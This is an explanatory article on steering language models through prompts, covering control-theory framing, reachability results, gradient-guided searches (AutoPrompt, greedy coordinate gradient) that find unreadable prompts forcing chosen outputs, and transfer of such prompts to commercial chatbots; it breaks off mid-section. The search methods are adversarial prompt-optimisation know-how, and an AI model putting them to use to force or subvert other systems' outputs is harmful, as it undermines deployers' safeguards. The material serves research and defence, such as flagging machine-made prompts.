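# Controlling language model outputs with prompts: short control prompts and controllers that write prompts at run time

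## How a prompt acts as a control input

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the input can change with each use. For example, a company may place standing instructions ahead of each customer's message, or a user may reword a question that got a poor answer. Prompt-based control does this systematically. Someone sets a target for the output, such as a certain word, length or tone, and looks for input text that produces it. Some methods search for a short fixed prompt. Others use a controller, which is ordinary code or a second model that writes prompts while the task is running. Both approaches borrow their terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to bring a system to a desired state through its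 inputs, as cruise control brings a car to a set speed.

### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, from a fixed vocabulary. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2023) gives a vocabulary size of 30,000 tokens for the Llama family of models and 65,536 for the Falcon family. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution, which is all the model itself produces in one pass.

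A separate, simpler step then picks one token from the list. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) gives the probability of a token as proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the model's score for that token and T is the temperature. Lowering T concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

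After the program picks a token, it appends the token to the input and runs the model again, so every generated token becomes part of the input for all later ones. The program repeats this until it picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities at each step, so if each of five tokens has probability 0.5, sampling produces that continuation about 3% of the time.

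Greedy decoding makes the output a fixed function of the input, so a prompt either produces a given output or it doesn't. Researchers who study control tend to assume greedy decoding for this reason. Most deployed chatbots sample their outputs, so a prompt produces a given output only with some probability.

### The parts of the control picture

Control theorists call the system they steer the plant. Here the plant is the controlled model, a language model whose weights stay fixed. Its input consists of the imposed text, which the steerer cannot change, and the control prompt, which the steerer chooses and adds. In *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, a blog post of December 2023, Bhargava describes the usual case in deployed software, where the developer writes the system prompt (standing instructions ahead of the conversation) but must accept any text that comes from the user or from tools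 such as a web browser.

The steerer also needs a readout, a function that turns an output into the quantity under control, to tell whether the output is right. The readout may return the last token, count words, or score a text for formality. The choice of readout changes how hard the task is, since many texts have exactly fifty words but only one is identical to a given paragraph.

The controller is whatever chooses control prompts while the task is running. It makes closed-loop control possible, which means measuring the output and using the measurement to decide what to do next. A thermostat does this with room temperature, while a heater on a timer is open-loop because it switches on at six whether or not the room is cold. Similarly, an instruction to write a hundred words, sent once, is open-loop control. It becomes closed-loop if a program counts the words in the draft, finds 140 and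 sends a request to cut 40.

The literature mostly classifies prompting as open-loop control. *When control meets large language models*, a 2026 survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, describes it as an open-loop feedforward mechanism in which a sequence of control tokens sets the model's course. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses the same label, even for a 2023 framework by Luo and colleagues that treats several rounds of prompting as one optimal control problem. The label fits a prompt written in advance, but it fits poorly when a controller inspects a draft before writing the next prompt, because the input then depends on a measurement. The definition of open loop doesn't depend on whether the input is text.

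Soatto and colleagues point out that a model generating text already has a kind of feedback, since each token it produces becomes part of its input. But this feedback does not compare the text with the steerer's target, so a model left to run after a single prompt is under open-loop control, however much it generates.

### A small example

The table shows next-token probabilities after the imposed text "The film was", with and without a control prompt in front of it. The numbers are invented for illustration.

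| Next token | "The film was" alone | With "A disappointed critic writes:" in front |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| long | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| bad | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| all other tokens together (none above 0.05) | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The weights are the same in both columns. Under greedy decoding, the model continues with "good" without the control prompt and with "bad" when the prompt is added. Under sampling, the prompt only changes how often each token appears. The model already produces "bad" 18% of the time without the prompt, and it still produces "good" 8% of the time with it.

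Under greedy decoding, an output can stay the same even when a prompt has brought it close to changing. A weaker prompt, for example, might have raised "bad" to 0.25 and lowered "good" to 0.26. The output would still have been "good", although the probabilities had shifted considerably and a slightly stronger prompt would have changed it to "bad".

In the next pass, the input is "A disappointed critic writes: The film was bad". The control prompt still influences the output, but so does the word the model has just added. Someone who wants the text to continue "bad but short" needs one prompt that gets three passes right, each of which depends on the ones before it. Bhargava and colleagues limited their experiments to a single output token to keep the problem computationally manageable, and left longer outputs to future work.

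### The formal description

The same picture can be written as a dynamical system. In the formulation of Bhargava and colleagues, which the survey by Nosrati and colleagues restates, the system consists of a vocabulary V and a model P that assigns next-token probabilities. Time runs in whole steps. The state x(t) is the entire token sequence at step t. The input u(t) is either one token from the vocabulary or the empty symbol ∅. A single rule moves the system forward:

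- if u(t) is a token, x(t+1) is x(t) with u(t) appended;
- if u(t) = ∅, x(t+1) is x(t) with a new token x′ appended, drawn from P(x′ | x(t)).

A readout h(x(t); r) returns the last r tokens of the state, and those count as the output.

The same rule also covers chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The steerer lets the system run for longer and applies the readout at the end, so the intermediate tokens are part of the state but not of the output. A conversation is a run in which stretches of user text alternate with stretches of ∅. The rule appends control tokens after the existing text, but the idea does not require this order. In their experiments, Bhargava and colleagues put the control prompt before the imposed text, which is also where a system prompt goes.

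The reachable set of an imposed text x₀ contains every output that some allowed control prompt can produce from it. Limiting prompts to at most k tokens shrinks this set. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of pairs (imposed text, target output) if, with prompts of at most k tokens, the target lies outside the reachable set for at most a fraction ε of the pairs. For example, if a dataset has 1,000 pairs and no prompt of ten tokens or fewer yields the target for 40 of them, the model is controllable with k = 10 and ε = 0.04. The value of ε depends on the dataset as well as the model, and easier targets would give a smaller ε for the same model.

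Reachability means that a suitable prompt exists, but not necessarily that anyone can find it with tolerable effort among the possible prompts, which number 30,000 to the tenth power for ten Llama tokens. It also concerns only the model's output. The first version of the paper defined a much stricter notion, in which the prompt must produce a chosen internal representation, meaning the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to the output. Bhargava and colleagues judged that level of control likely intractable with the technology of the time.

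### How this differs from a physical system

Control theory developed around machines whose state varies continuously, and Bhargava and colleagues list three ways a language model differs from them.

Both the state and time are discrete. A word cannot be adjusted slightly, the way an engineer can open a valve one per cent more and expect slightly more flow. Replacing one token with another may change the output completely or not at all. There is also no agreed measure of how far apart two prompts are. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* makes this criticism of the framework of Luo and colleagues, and adds that the framework does not guarantee that successive prompts converge on the target.

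The state of a language model gets longer with every step, whereas the temperature of a room is always a single number. A bad sentence stays in the input and keeps influencing what follows unless the surrounding software removes it or starts over. Soatto and colleagues instead describe the state as a window of fixed length. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out each time a new one is added. The two descriptions are equivalent for short texts. In a long enough run, however, the fixed-window description implies that the original control prompt eventually drops out of the state, and someone has to insert it again for it to have any effect.

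Finally, each new token comes from either the steerer or the model. In the formal rule above, a control token replaces a generated one. By contrast, a heater warms a room while the room loses heat through its walls, and the two effects add up. The steerer can in principle interrupt the model at any step, but in a chat they take turns, so corrections wait until the model has finished a stretch of text.

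### Other ways to steer a model

The alternatives to prompting act on the model's weights, its internal computation or its finished output. Fine-tuning and model editing change the weights, and the effect lasts until someone changes them again. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the intermediate values at some layer, so the effect lasts only while the vector is being added. Post-processing edits, re-ranks or blocks the output after the model has generated it.

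Anyone who can send text to a model can use a control prompt, though some methods of searching for one require access to the model's weights or activations. Bhargava and colleagues compared prompting with changing the weights and with post-processing, and called it the least invasive, cheapest and least understood of the three.

### Where the idea of prompt-writing controllers came from

Soatto and colleagues published the earlier of the two founding treatments in May 2023. They treat a chatbot's user as the controller, who supplies input on alternate turns. They also give the designer a second control input, an additional prompt such as "be nice", which can work against a hostile user. They consider only what they call meaningful sentences, roughly those that a person could have written and posted on the internet, because nearly all possible token sequences are gibberish. A model is controllable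 in their sense if, for every meaningful sentence, some input leads to it with probability close to one. They conclude that a well-trained chatbot meets this standard, but their argument rests on a postulate they call its most fragile element.

A preprint by Bhargava and colleagues followed in October 2023, reporting experiments that searched for short prompts that force a chosen next token. The searches succeeded often enough that, in the first version, the researchers argued that such high controllability opens the way to controllers, "programmatic or otherwise", that build prompts at run time. Bhargava argued similarly in a blog post that December that software built on a language model contains a somewhat unpredictable system, and that developers need to write a programmatic controller to keep it working as intended whatever users type.

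The experiments were still far from a working controller. Finding a prompt for one token of output took minutes, at roughly one to four minutes for each added prompt token with a seven-billion-parameter model, and nobody had yet shown a controller doing this during a live task. The discussion in the final version of the paper, from July 2024, omits the sentence and instead lists open problems, including how to combine language models with other kinds of control modules and how well one language model can learn to control another when trained specifically to do so.

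## Finding a short prompt that produces a chosen token

In their 2023 experiments, Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia, chose a target token for each, and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make a language model continue the passage with that token. They found such a prompt in at least 97% of cases when the target was the next token in the article, but in fewer than half when the target was drawn from the whole vocabulary. Interpreting these figures requires knowing exactly how success was defined and how the search works.

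### Reachable sets and k-ε controllability

Let x₀ be the imposed text, u the control prompt and |u| the number of tokens in u. For a single output token under greedy decoding, the reachable set is

Rₖ(x₀) = {y : for some u with |u| ≤ k, y is the most probable token after u followed by x₀}.

The output is read only after x₀, so the steerer cannot type the target into the prompt and count that as output.

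In the strict sense, a model is controllable if the reachable set of every imposed text contains every possible output. Nobody can check this by experiment, because there is no limit to the number of possible texts. The k-ε measure avoids the problem by using a dataset D. It requires that, for a pair (x₀, y) drawn at random from D,

Pr{y ∉ Rₖ(x₀)} ≤ ε.

Suppose a dataset has ten pairs. The shortest working prompts for nine of them have 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 10 tokens, and no prompt of ten tokens or fewer works for the last pair.

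| Longest prompt allowed (k) | Targets reached, out of ten | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.1 |

With k = 4, the model is controllable with ε = 0.3. It is also controllable with ε = 0.5, because ε is only an upper bound, so the smallest ε that meets the definition is the most informative. This smallest ε cannot increase as k grows, because every prompt allowed at one value of k is also allowed at larger values.

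In practice, nobody knows the shortest working prompts in advance, so researchers have to search for them. Finding a working prompt proves that a target is reachable, but a search can miss prompts that work, so the measured share of reachable targets is a lower limit on the true share. For example, if a search on the toy dataset missed every working prompt for the target that needs six tokens, the measured ε at k = 10 would be 0.2 instead of the true 0.1.

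### Prompts of one to three tokens

Bhargava and colleagues tried prompt lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens in that order and stopped at the first length that worked. For the first three lengths they used a method of their own, greedy back-generation:

1. Put each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, in front of the imposed text, and compute the probability of the target each time.
2. Keep the token that gives the target the highest probability.
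3. For a longer prompt, repeat the process with each token placed in front of the prompt so far.

The prompt grows backwards, away from the imposed text. The method tests every one-token prompt, so a failure at k = 1 proves that no one-token prompt works. For two or three tokens, it tests only some of the possible combinations. With Falcon's 65,536 tokens, building a three-token prompt takes about 197,000 trials, while testing every three-token prompt would take about 280 trillion. The method can therefore miss a good pair of tokens if neither has much effect alone.

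The method needs only the model's output probabilities, but it was slow. On a model with 40 billion parameters (the weights set in training), it took 5 to 20 minutes per added token using two data-centre graphics processors.

### Gradient-guided substitution

For prompts of four tokens or more, Bhargava and colleagues got better results from a method that starts with a complete prompt and improves it by swapping tokens. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) had adapted an existing search of this kind to find out, without further training, what a language model had learned. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in blanks in text.

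One of their tasks was to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They added a few extra tokens and a blank after the sentence, then looked at the probability the model assigned to each word that could fill the blank. The probability of a positive verdict was the sum of the probabilities of a set of words assigned to it, such as "marvelous". They searched for extra tokens that made the correct verdict as probable as possible across many reviews.

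Testing every token at every position would be expensive, so Shin and colleagues used the model's gradient to draw up a shortlist. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else with it. The gradient gives the rate at which the log-probability of the correct verdict would change if those numbers moved slightly. If g is the gradient at one position, e(w) the embedding of a candidate token w, and e(c) the embedding of the current token, the estimated effect of the swap is

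change in log-probability ≈ (e(w) − e(c)) · g.

The term e(c) · g is the same for every candidate, so the candidates can be ranked by e(w) · g alone. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient, and computing e(w) · g for each candidate then scores the whole vocabulary.

In an invented example where each embedding has only two numbers, the gradient is (2, −1) and the current token is at (0.1, 0.3), which gives it a score of −0.1. A candidate at (0.5, 0.1) scores 0.9 and another at (0.2, −0.6) scores 1.0, so their estimated gains are 1.0 and 1.1, and both go on the shortlist. Running the model with each candidate may then show that the first raises the log-probability by 0.4 while the second lowers it. The estimate is accurate only for small changes to the embedding, and swapping one token for another usually makes a large change. Shin and colleagues therefore tested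 every token on a shortlist of 10 to 100 candidates, kept the best and repeated the process.

The best prompt for RoBERTa put the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. With it, the model classified 91.4% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 85.2% for the handwritten prompt, "this movie was" followed by a blank. For BERT, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. Training the weights further gave even higher accuracy, 96.7% for RoBERTa and 93.5% for BERT.

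AutoPrompt, a static prompt optimiser, looks for one prompt to use with every input of a task, but Bhargava and colleagues needed a new prompt for each pair of passage and target. They used greedy coordinate gradient, a descendant of AutoPrompt that starts from random tokens and shortlists replacements for every position at once. In each of 34 rounds, their program tested 768 random single-token swaps from shortlists of 128 tokens per position and kept the best. It therefore tested about 26,000 prompts for each length tried, while a Falcon model has roughly 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token prompts. Each search took about two minutes with a seven-billion-parameter model. Unlike back-generation, greedy coordinate gradient requires access to the model's weights to compute gradients.

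### How many targets the searches reached

The experiments used Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, three models released in 2023 whose names give their parameter counts in billions. All three are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The table shows the share of targets for which Bhargava and colleagues found a working prompt of at most ten tokens.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
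|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the article | 97.16% of 5,000 | 98.64% of 5,000 | 97.00% of 500 |
| Each of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | 89.39% of 1,875 | 85.49% of 1,875 | 85.71% of 750 |
| A token drawn uniformly from all ranks | 46.43% of 616 | not tested | not tested |

In the true-next-token test, the imposed text was 8 to 32 tokens long. This was the easiest of the three tests, because these models are trained to predict the next token. Many of the targets were probably among the tokens the model ranked as most likely before the search began.

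The test with the 75 most likely tokens is harder, since the prompt has to make even the 75th most likely token rank first. The 1,875 cases come from only 25 passages with 75 targets each, so one unusually difficult passage could affect 4% of the total. The Falcon-40b test used just ten passages.

Targets sampled uniformly from the 65,536-token vocabulary are the hardest. Half of them come from its less likely half, which includes word fragments and symbols that would almost never follow the passage. The searches still found prompts that produce 286 of the 616 targets. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

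Among the targets that the searches reached, a target's original rank barely predicted how long the prompt had to be. Its original probability was a slightly better predictor, since targets that were already very probable never needed a long prompt. Targets with a low original probability could need either a short prompt or a long one.

A token's rank still mattered, but it affected whether a search succeeded far more than it affected the length of successful prompts. Searches found prompts that made Falcon-7b produce 89% of its 75 most likely tokens, but only 46% of tokens from all ranks.

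The logarithm of ε fell roughly linearly as the prompt length k increased, so each added token removed about the same proportion of the remaining failures. Bhargava and colleagues do not know whether this pattern holds beyond ten tokens or for other kinds of text.

### What the reachability figures leave open

Failing to find a prompt is weak evidence that none exists, because the search tests only 26,000 of 10⁴⁸ possible prompts. A better search might reach many of the 330 targets left unreached in the uniform test. The search also skips prompt lengths of 5, 7 and 9 tokens, so it records a target that needs five tokens as needing six.

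All the percentages assume greedy decoding, so a target counts as reached if it is the most likely next token, even if its probability is only 5%. A chatbot that samples its output would produce that target about once in twenty attempts. The searches tried to maximize the target's probability, but a prompt counted as a success as soon as the target ranked first.

The passages were also short. A ten-token prompt placed before eight tokens of imposed text makes up more than half of the input. A theorem about attention, explained in the next section, gives some reason to expect that longer passages make the output harder to control, and Bhargava and colleagues call for experiments with longer texts. They also caution against comparing model families directly, because Llama and Falcon divide text into tokens differently, so ten tokens do not hold the same amount of text in both.

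### Longer outputs

The 2023 experiments targeted only one output token, but a ten-token prompt can also produce a whole chosen clause. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) began with passages of 35 to 80 tokens from Wikipedia. They had a model continue each passage under greedy decoding until the sentence ended or the continuation reached 25 tokens. They then searched for ten tokens that could replace the passage and make the model write exactly the same continuation.

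They ran up to 50 rounds of a variant of greedy coordinate gradient for each target. For Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, they collected 208 working prompts. The continuations averaged 8.4 tokens, and the original passages averaged 39 tokens. In one case, a string that included "pulls proper Ryan", "critics" and a final opening quotation mark made the model write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The original passage introduced a quotation from a critic.

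These results show that exact control over several tokens is possible, but not how often a search succeeds, because Rakotonirina and colleagues discarded the failed searches and did not count the attempts. The model had already written each target continuation in response to an ordinary passage, so every target was known to be reachable with a longer prompt. An arbitrary sentence could be much harder to produce. The ten tokens were also the model's entire input, so they did not have to overcome any imposed text.

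Instead of fixing the exact words, a search can aim for a prompt that has the same overall effect as another one. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took an ordinary prompt p\*, drew 100 outputs from the model, and looked for a different prompt p that would make those outputs as probable as possible. They measured the remaining gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two prompts give identical probabilities for every output:

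d(p\* ‖ p) = average of [log P(output | p\*) − log P(output | p)] over outputs drawn with p\*.

One of the prompts was "Describe the star formation process." Given the 100 outputs, GPT-4 produced "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The search produced a garbled string ending in "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. With natural logarithms, a typical output of the original prompt is about 80 times less probable with the garbled string than with the original, and about 12 million times less probable with the readable question, though a human reader would probably judge the question to be closer to the original prompt.

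Across 100 prompts, searches that began from GPT-4's suggestion ended closer to the original than that suggestion in 92% of comparisons, versus 54% for searches that began from arbitrary tokens. The starting point strongly affects the result, which suggests that failures often come from the search itself.

### Instruction-tuned models

Chatbots run on instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Rakotonirina and colleagues included one such model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, and collected 104 ten-token prompts that reproduced its continuations exactly. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied 17 open models of up to three billion parameters. Eight were instruction-tuned and had a base version in the same study.

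For each model, they ran searches for 1,200 ordinary prompts and counted a result as a success if its divergence was at most 10. Success rates ranged from 52% to 93% on the instruction-tuned models and from 44% to 96% on the base models. The instruction-tuned version had the lower rate in five of the eight pairs and the higher rate in the other three. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, successes rose from 532 with the base version to 1,079 with the instruction-tuned one. For Llama 3.2 1B, they fell from 891 with the base version to 765 with the instruction-tuned one.

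Instruction tuning thus had no consistent effect on whether the search succeeded. But a divergence of 10 is a loose standard, and matching a model's typical answers differs from forcing one chosen token, so the counts cannot replace the reachability test that Bhargava and colleagues ran on base models. The counts also come from models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

### Filler tokens, key tokens and the last token

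The prompts that these searches produce look like noise, but Rakotonirina and colleagues found some order in them by changing them and observing the output. In one test, they deleted tokens one by one as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. About 73% of the prompts for Pythia-6.9B could lose at least one token, and those prompts lost 2.6 of their ten on average. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-linguistic tokens made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of those that remained. Some tokens are probably there only because the search must fill a fixed number of positions.

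After removing those tokens, they tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. The median number of substitutes was 15 and the average was 303. Tokens with many substitutes act as fillers, which have to be present but can be almost anything. When a token has few substitutes, they tend to be related to it in meaning. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran".

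Replacing a key token sometimes changed the output in a sensible way. One prompt, a meaningless string except for the word "Phoenix", made the model describe a place as the largest city in Arizona. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix", the continuation ended in "Canada" instead. So at least part of the prompt's effect comes from the ordinary meanings of its words.

The last token of the prompt matters most. Deleting or replacing it almost always ruined the output. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens within the prompts never occur in the model's training data, but the pair formed by the last prompt token and the first output token is about as common as neighbouring pairs in natural text. One example is the opening quotation mark before the critic's sentence. Similarly, AutoPrompt's string for film reviews ended in "totally", a natural word to put before a judgement.

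The order of the tokens matters too. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each prompt and compared the new outputs with the old ones using BLEU, which measures overlap in words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.03 when they shuffled all the tokens and 0.06 when they left the last one in place, so the order of the earlier tokens matters even when the last token is fixed.

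The same tests gave similar results on ordinary text. The researchers could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. This suggests that the searches exploit how models process any text.

Only 27% of the OLMo instruction-tuned model's prompts could lose a token and still produce the chosen token, compared with 60% to 86% for the five base models.

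The 2023 study by Melamed and colleagues seems to contradict the finding about fillers. Replacing single tokens with a marker for unknown text disturbed the machine-made prompts more than the ordinary ones, and few tokens were dispensable. But Melamed and colleagues counted any shift in the output probabilities, while Rakotonirina and colleagues counted only changes in the greedy output, which can stay the same when the probabilities shift. The marker is also only one possible replacement, and it may be a disruptive one. In the 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues deleted tokens instead and found that one token usually had a large effect while most of the others had little. In base models, that token was most often a punctuation mark.

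### Why the prompts are unreadable

The search selects only for the probability of the target, and readable sequences are a tiny fraction of all token sequences, so making one useful swap after another is unlikely to produce readable text. The prompts in the 2025 study relied more on tokens that are rare in the training data than ordinary prompts did. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models may have learned less about rare tokens, which could give those tokens a stronger signal during the search.

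Prompts tend to perform worse when they are required to be readable. In the 2023 study, penalizing improbable wording produced prompts with fewer strange tokens, but the search without the penalty came closer to the original prompt in 70% of comparisons. Restricting the vocabulary to common English tokens removed many odd characters and made no clear difference to the match.

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, found a similar trade-off when classifying film reviews with DistilGPT2, a small and old model. They rewarded prompts for accuracy and also for low perplexity, which means that another language model assigns the text a high probability. Without the second reward, five-token prompts reached 81% accuracy, and a sample prompt was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". With a small reward for low perplexity, accuracy fell to 71%, and the sample was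 "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". The second prompt makes no more sense than the first, so perplexity is evidently a poor substitute for human judgement, and these experiments do not establish how much accuracy would be lost by using a readable prompt. A later section looks at how accurately people can steer models with ordinary requests.

### Traces inside the model

A machine-made prompt and an ordinary one can lead to similar outputs even though the model processes them differently. In the 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues recorded the model's intermediate values at the last prompt token in each layer, or successive stage of computation. They then trained a simple classifier that told the two kinds of prompt apart with high accuracy, even when it used only a few of the values. The classifier did little better than chance at separating ordinary prompts from other ordinary prompts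 or from random ones, so the difference it detected seems to involve more than the text being gibberish.

The researchers tested whether those values also produced the effect by setting them to zero and measuring how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. This changed the output more than zeroing random values did, but in most layers it affected ordinary prompts about as much as machine-made ones. So although the values identify a machine-made prompt, they are not a special mechanism that makes it work.

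The researchers also converted the intermediate values at each layer into next-token probabilities, to see at which layer the two prompts' predictions began to agree. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, they tended to differ more from the start but also converged at the end. A model can thus reach nearly the same prediction through different intermediate values. Because the traces appear before the model has finished processing the input, Melamed and colleagues suggest that an operator could use such a classifier to flag machine-made prompts early.

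### Transfer to other models

A prompt found on one model often works on another. This matters because companies rarely release the weights of commercial models, so outsiders cannot compute gradients for them. In 2023, Melamed and colleagues took 100 garbled prompts they had found on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and gave them unchanged to other models. GPT-4 then rated each response from 1 to 3 for how well it answered the original readable prompt.

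| Model given the prompts | Responses rated 3, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (where the search ran) | 71 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 |

More than half of the prompts received the top rating on all 14 models except Claude 3 Haiku. All the commercial models in the table are now well out of date.

The searches that produced these prompts started from GPT-4's readable suggestions, and recognisable pieces often survived. For instance, the garbled version of "Name two ways to aerate soil" still contains "aerate soil". A capable model could work out the task from such pieces, much as a person can understand a badly misspelled question. The rating is also high for any good answer to the original prompt, so it doesn't show that an exact output carries over between models. A ten-token string that forces one particular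 token in Falcon-7b may well not force it in another model.

Melamed and colleagues also tested transfer when the search did not start from readable text, using Pythia models that differ only in size, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how closely each prompt matched the original, both on the model where they found it and on the others. Prompts from larger models worked very well on smaller ones. Prompts from smaller models transferred less well to larger ones, which is a drawback of searching on a small open model to save computing time.

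## What theory says a prompt can and cannot reach

A failed search does not prove that no prompt can reach a target, so proving this usually takes a mathematical argument about the model. Since 2023, researchers have published several such arguments, along with others showing that suitable prompts must exist. The results rest on different assumptions, and Nosrati and colleagues found no unified framework linking control theory and language models. Different results address whether a prompt exists, how long it must be, or how hard it is to find. Several hold only for models that researchers constructed for the proof.

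### Counting prompts and outputs

The simplest limit comes from counting. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one output for a given imposed text, so there cannot be more reachable outputs than prompts. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 30,000¹⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens, but 30,000²⁰ texts of twenty tokens. These prompts can reach at most about one in 30,000¹⁰ of those texts, however good the search is.

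*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that also covers sampling. For any model and any chosen probability, some long answers stay below that probability under every prompt much shorter than the answer.

This limit on prompt length applies to every deployed model, but it matters little in practice because nearly all twenty-token sequences are gibberish that nobody would want as output. It is also consistent with the experiments of Rakotonirina and colleagues, where ten-token prompts reproduced whole clauses, because the targets were sentences the model had already written.

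Different prompts can also lead to the same output, which shrinks the reachable set further. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens on its own and got 24,426 different completions.

### The self-attention control theorem

Bhargava and colleagues studied how models process text to look for a limit on what a prompt can do. Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token's vector of numbers, initially its embedding, through many layers. Information moves between tokens in the attention layers, so this is where a prompt can influence the imposed text.

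An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices, W_q, W_key and W_v, to get a query, a key and a value. It then scores every token j from the position of token i:

s_ij = (query of i · key of j) / √d_key,

where d_key is the number of entries in a key. The layer raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights that add up to one. The output at position i is the average of all the values with these weights.

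Suppose a steerer puts k prompt tokens in front of the imposed text and wants the layer to produce a particular vector at each imposed position. Without a prompt, the layer already produces some vector there. Part of it is parallel to the target and the rest is orthogonal, meaning at right angles to it. If the target points due east, the orthogonal part is any movement north or south, and the prompt has to cancel it exactly. The theorem states that the target is unreachable if, at any imposed position i,

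length of the orthogonal part > kγ, where γ = (e^α / g) σ_v M_u.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- M_u is the length of the longest vector a prompt token can have, and σ_v is the largest singular value of W_v, the most that this matrix can stretch a vector. Their product is the longest value a prompt token can contribute.
- α = σ_q σ_key M_u M_x / √d_key, where σ_q and σ_key are the largest singular values of W_q and W_key, and M_x is the length of the longest imposed vector. No prompt token can get a score above α.
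- g is the sum of e^s over the scores s that the imposed tokens get from position i.

Both g and γ can differ between positions. If γ is large, a single prompt token could outweigh much of the imposed text.

The proof compares what the imposed text and the prompt contribute to the output:

1. Let D be the sum of e^s over the prompt tokens. The imposed text then has a share g/(g + D) of the total weight, and the prompt has D/(g + D).
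2. The imposed text's contribution keeps the direction it had without the prompt, but shrinks by the factor g/(g + D). Its orthogonal part shrinks by the same factor.
3. The prompt's contribution can be no longer than its share of the weight times the longest possible value, or D/(g + D) × σ_v M_u.
4. To cancel the orthogonal part, the prompt's contribution must be at least as long. Multiplying both sides by g + D gives the requirement g × (original orthogonal part) ≤ D σ_v M_u.
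5. Since no score exceeds α, D is at most ke^α. If the orthogonal part is longer than kγ, the requirement fails for every prompt of k tokens.

For example, let α = 1, g = 8 and σ_v M_u = 1. Then γ = 2.718/8, or about 0.34. The table compares the thresholds with those for α = 10.

| Prompt tokens (k) | kγ with α = 1 | kγ with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 2,753 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 5,507 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 8,260 |

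With α = 1, an orthogonal part of length 0.9 rules out prompts of one or two tokens. It doesn't rule out three-token prompts, but those could still fail, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for failure.

With α = 10, the theorem becomes almost useless because the threshold is 2,753. The output without a prompt is an average of the imposed tokens' values, so if their vectors are at most as long as the prompt's, the output's length is at most 1 in this example and can never exceed that threshold. If every imposed token has a score of zero, each adds 1 to g, and the text would need more than 24,000 tokens before an orthogonal part of 0.9 ruled out even a one-token prompt.

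The bound is often loose because α reflects the worst case, in which a prompt token lines up perfectly with the directions that the matrices stretch most. Bhargava and colleagues note that the bound is loose when a matrix has a few large singular values and many small ones.

The formula does give a reason to expect that longer passages are harder to control. Each extra imposed token adds a positive amount to g and so lowers the threshold. (A remark in the paper's appendix states that a larger g may make targets easier to reach, but the theorem implies the opposite.)

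The theorem concerns whether a prompt of a given length exists, and only for one attention layer. A full model has many layers with other operations between them, and Bhargava and colleagues describe extending the theorem to such models as an open problem. The theorem also requires an exact vector at every imposed position. Producing a chosen token is much easier, because the token only has to rank first at the last position, and many different vectors achieve that. A developer therefore cannot use the theorem to certify that a deployed model will never write a certain word.

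### What a prompt leaves unchanged in attention

Petrov and colleagues found a limit that doesn't depend on such a loose bound. They studied two methods that allow more freedom than text prompts. A soft prompt uses arbitrary vectors, or "virtual tokens", in place of the vectors of real tokens. Prefix-tuning inserts chosen vectors at every layer. Every text prompt is a special case of a soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a text prompt cannot do anything that a prefix cannot.

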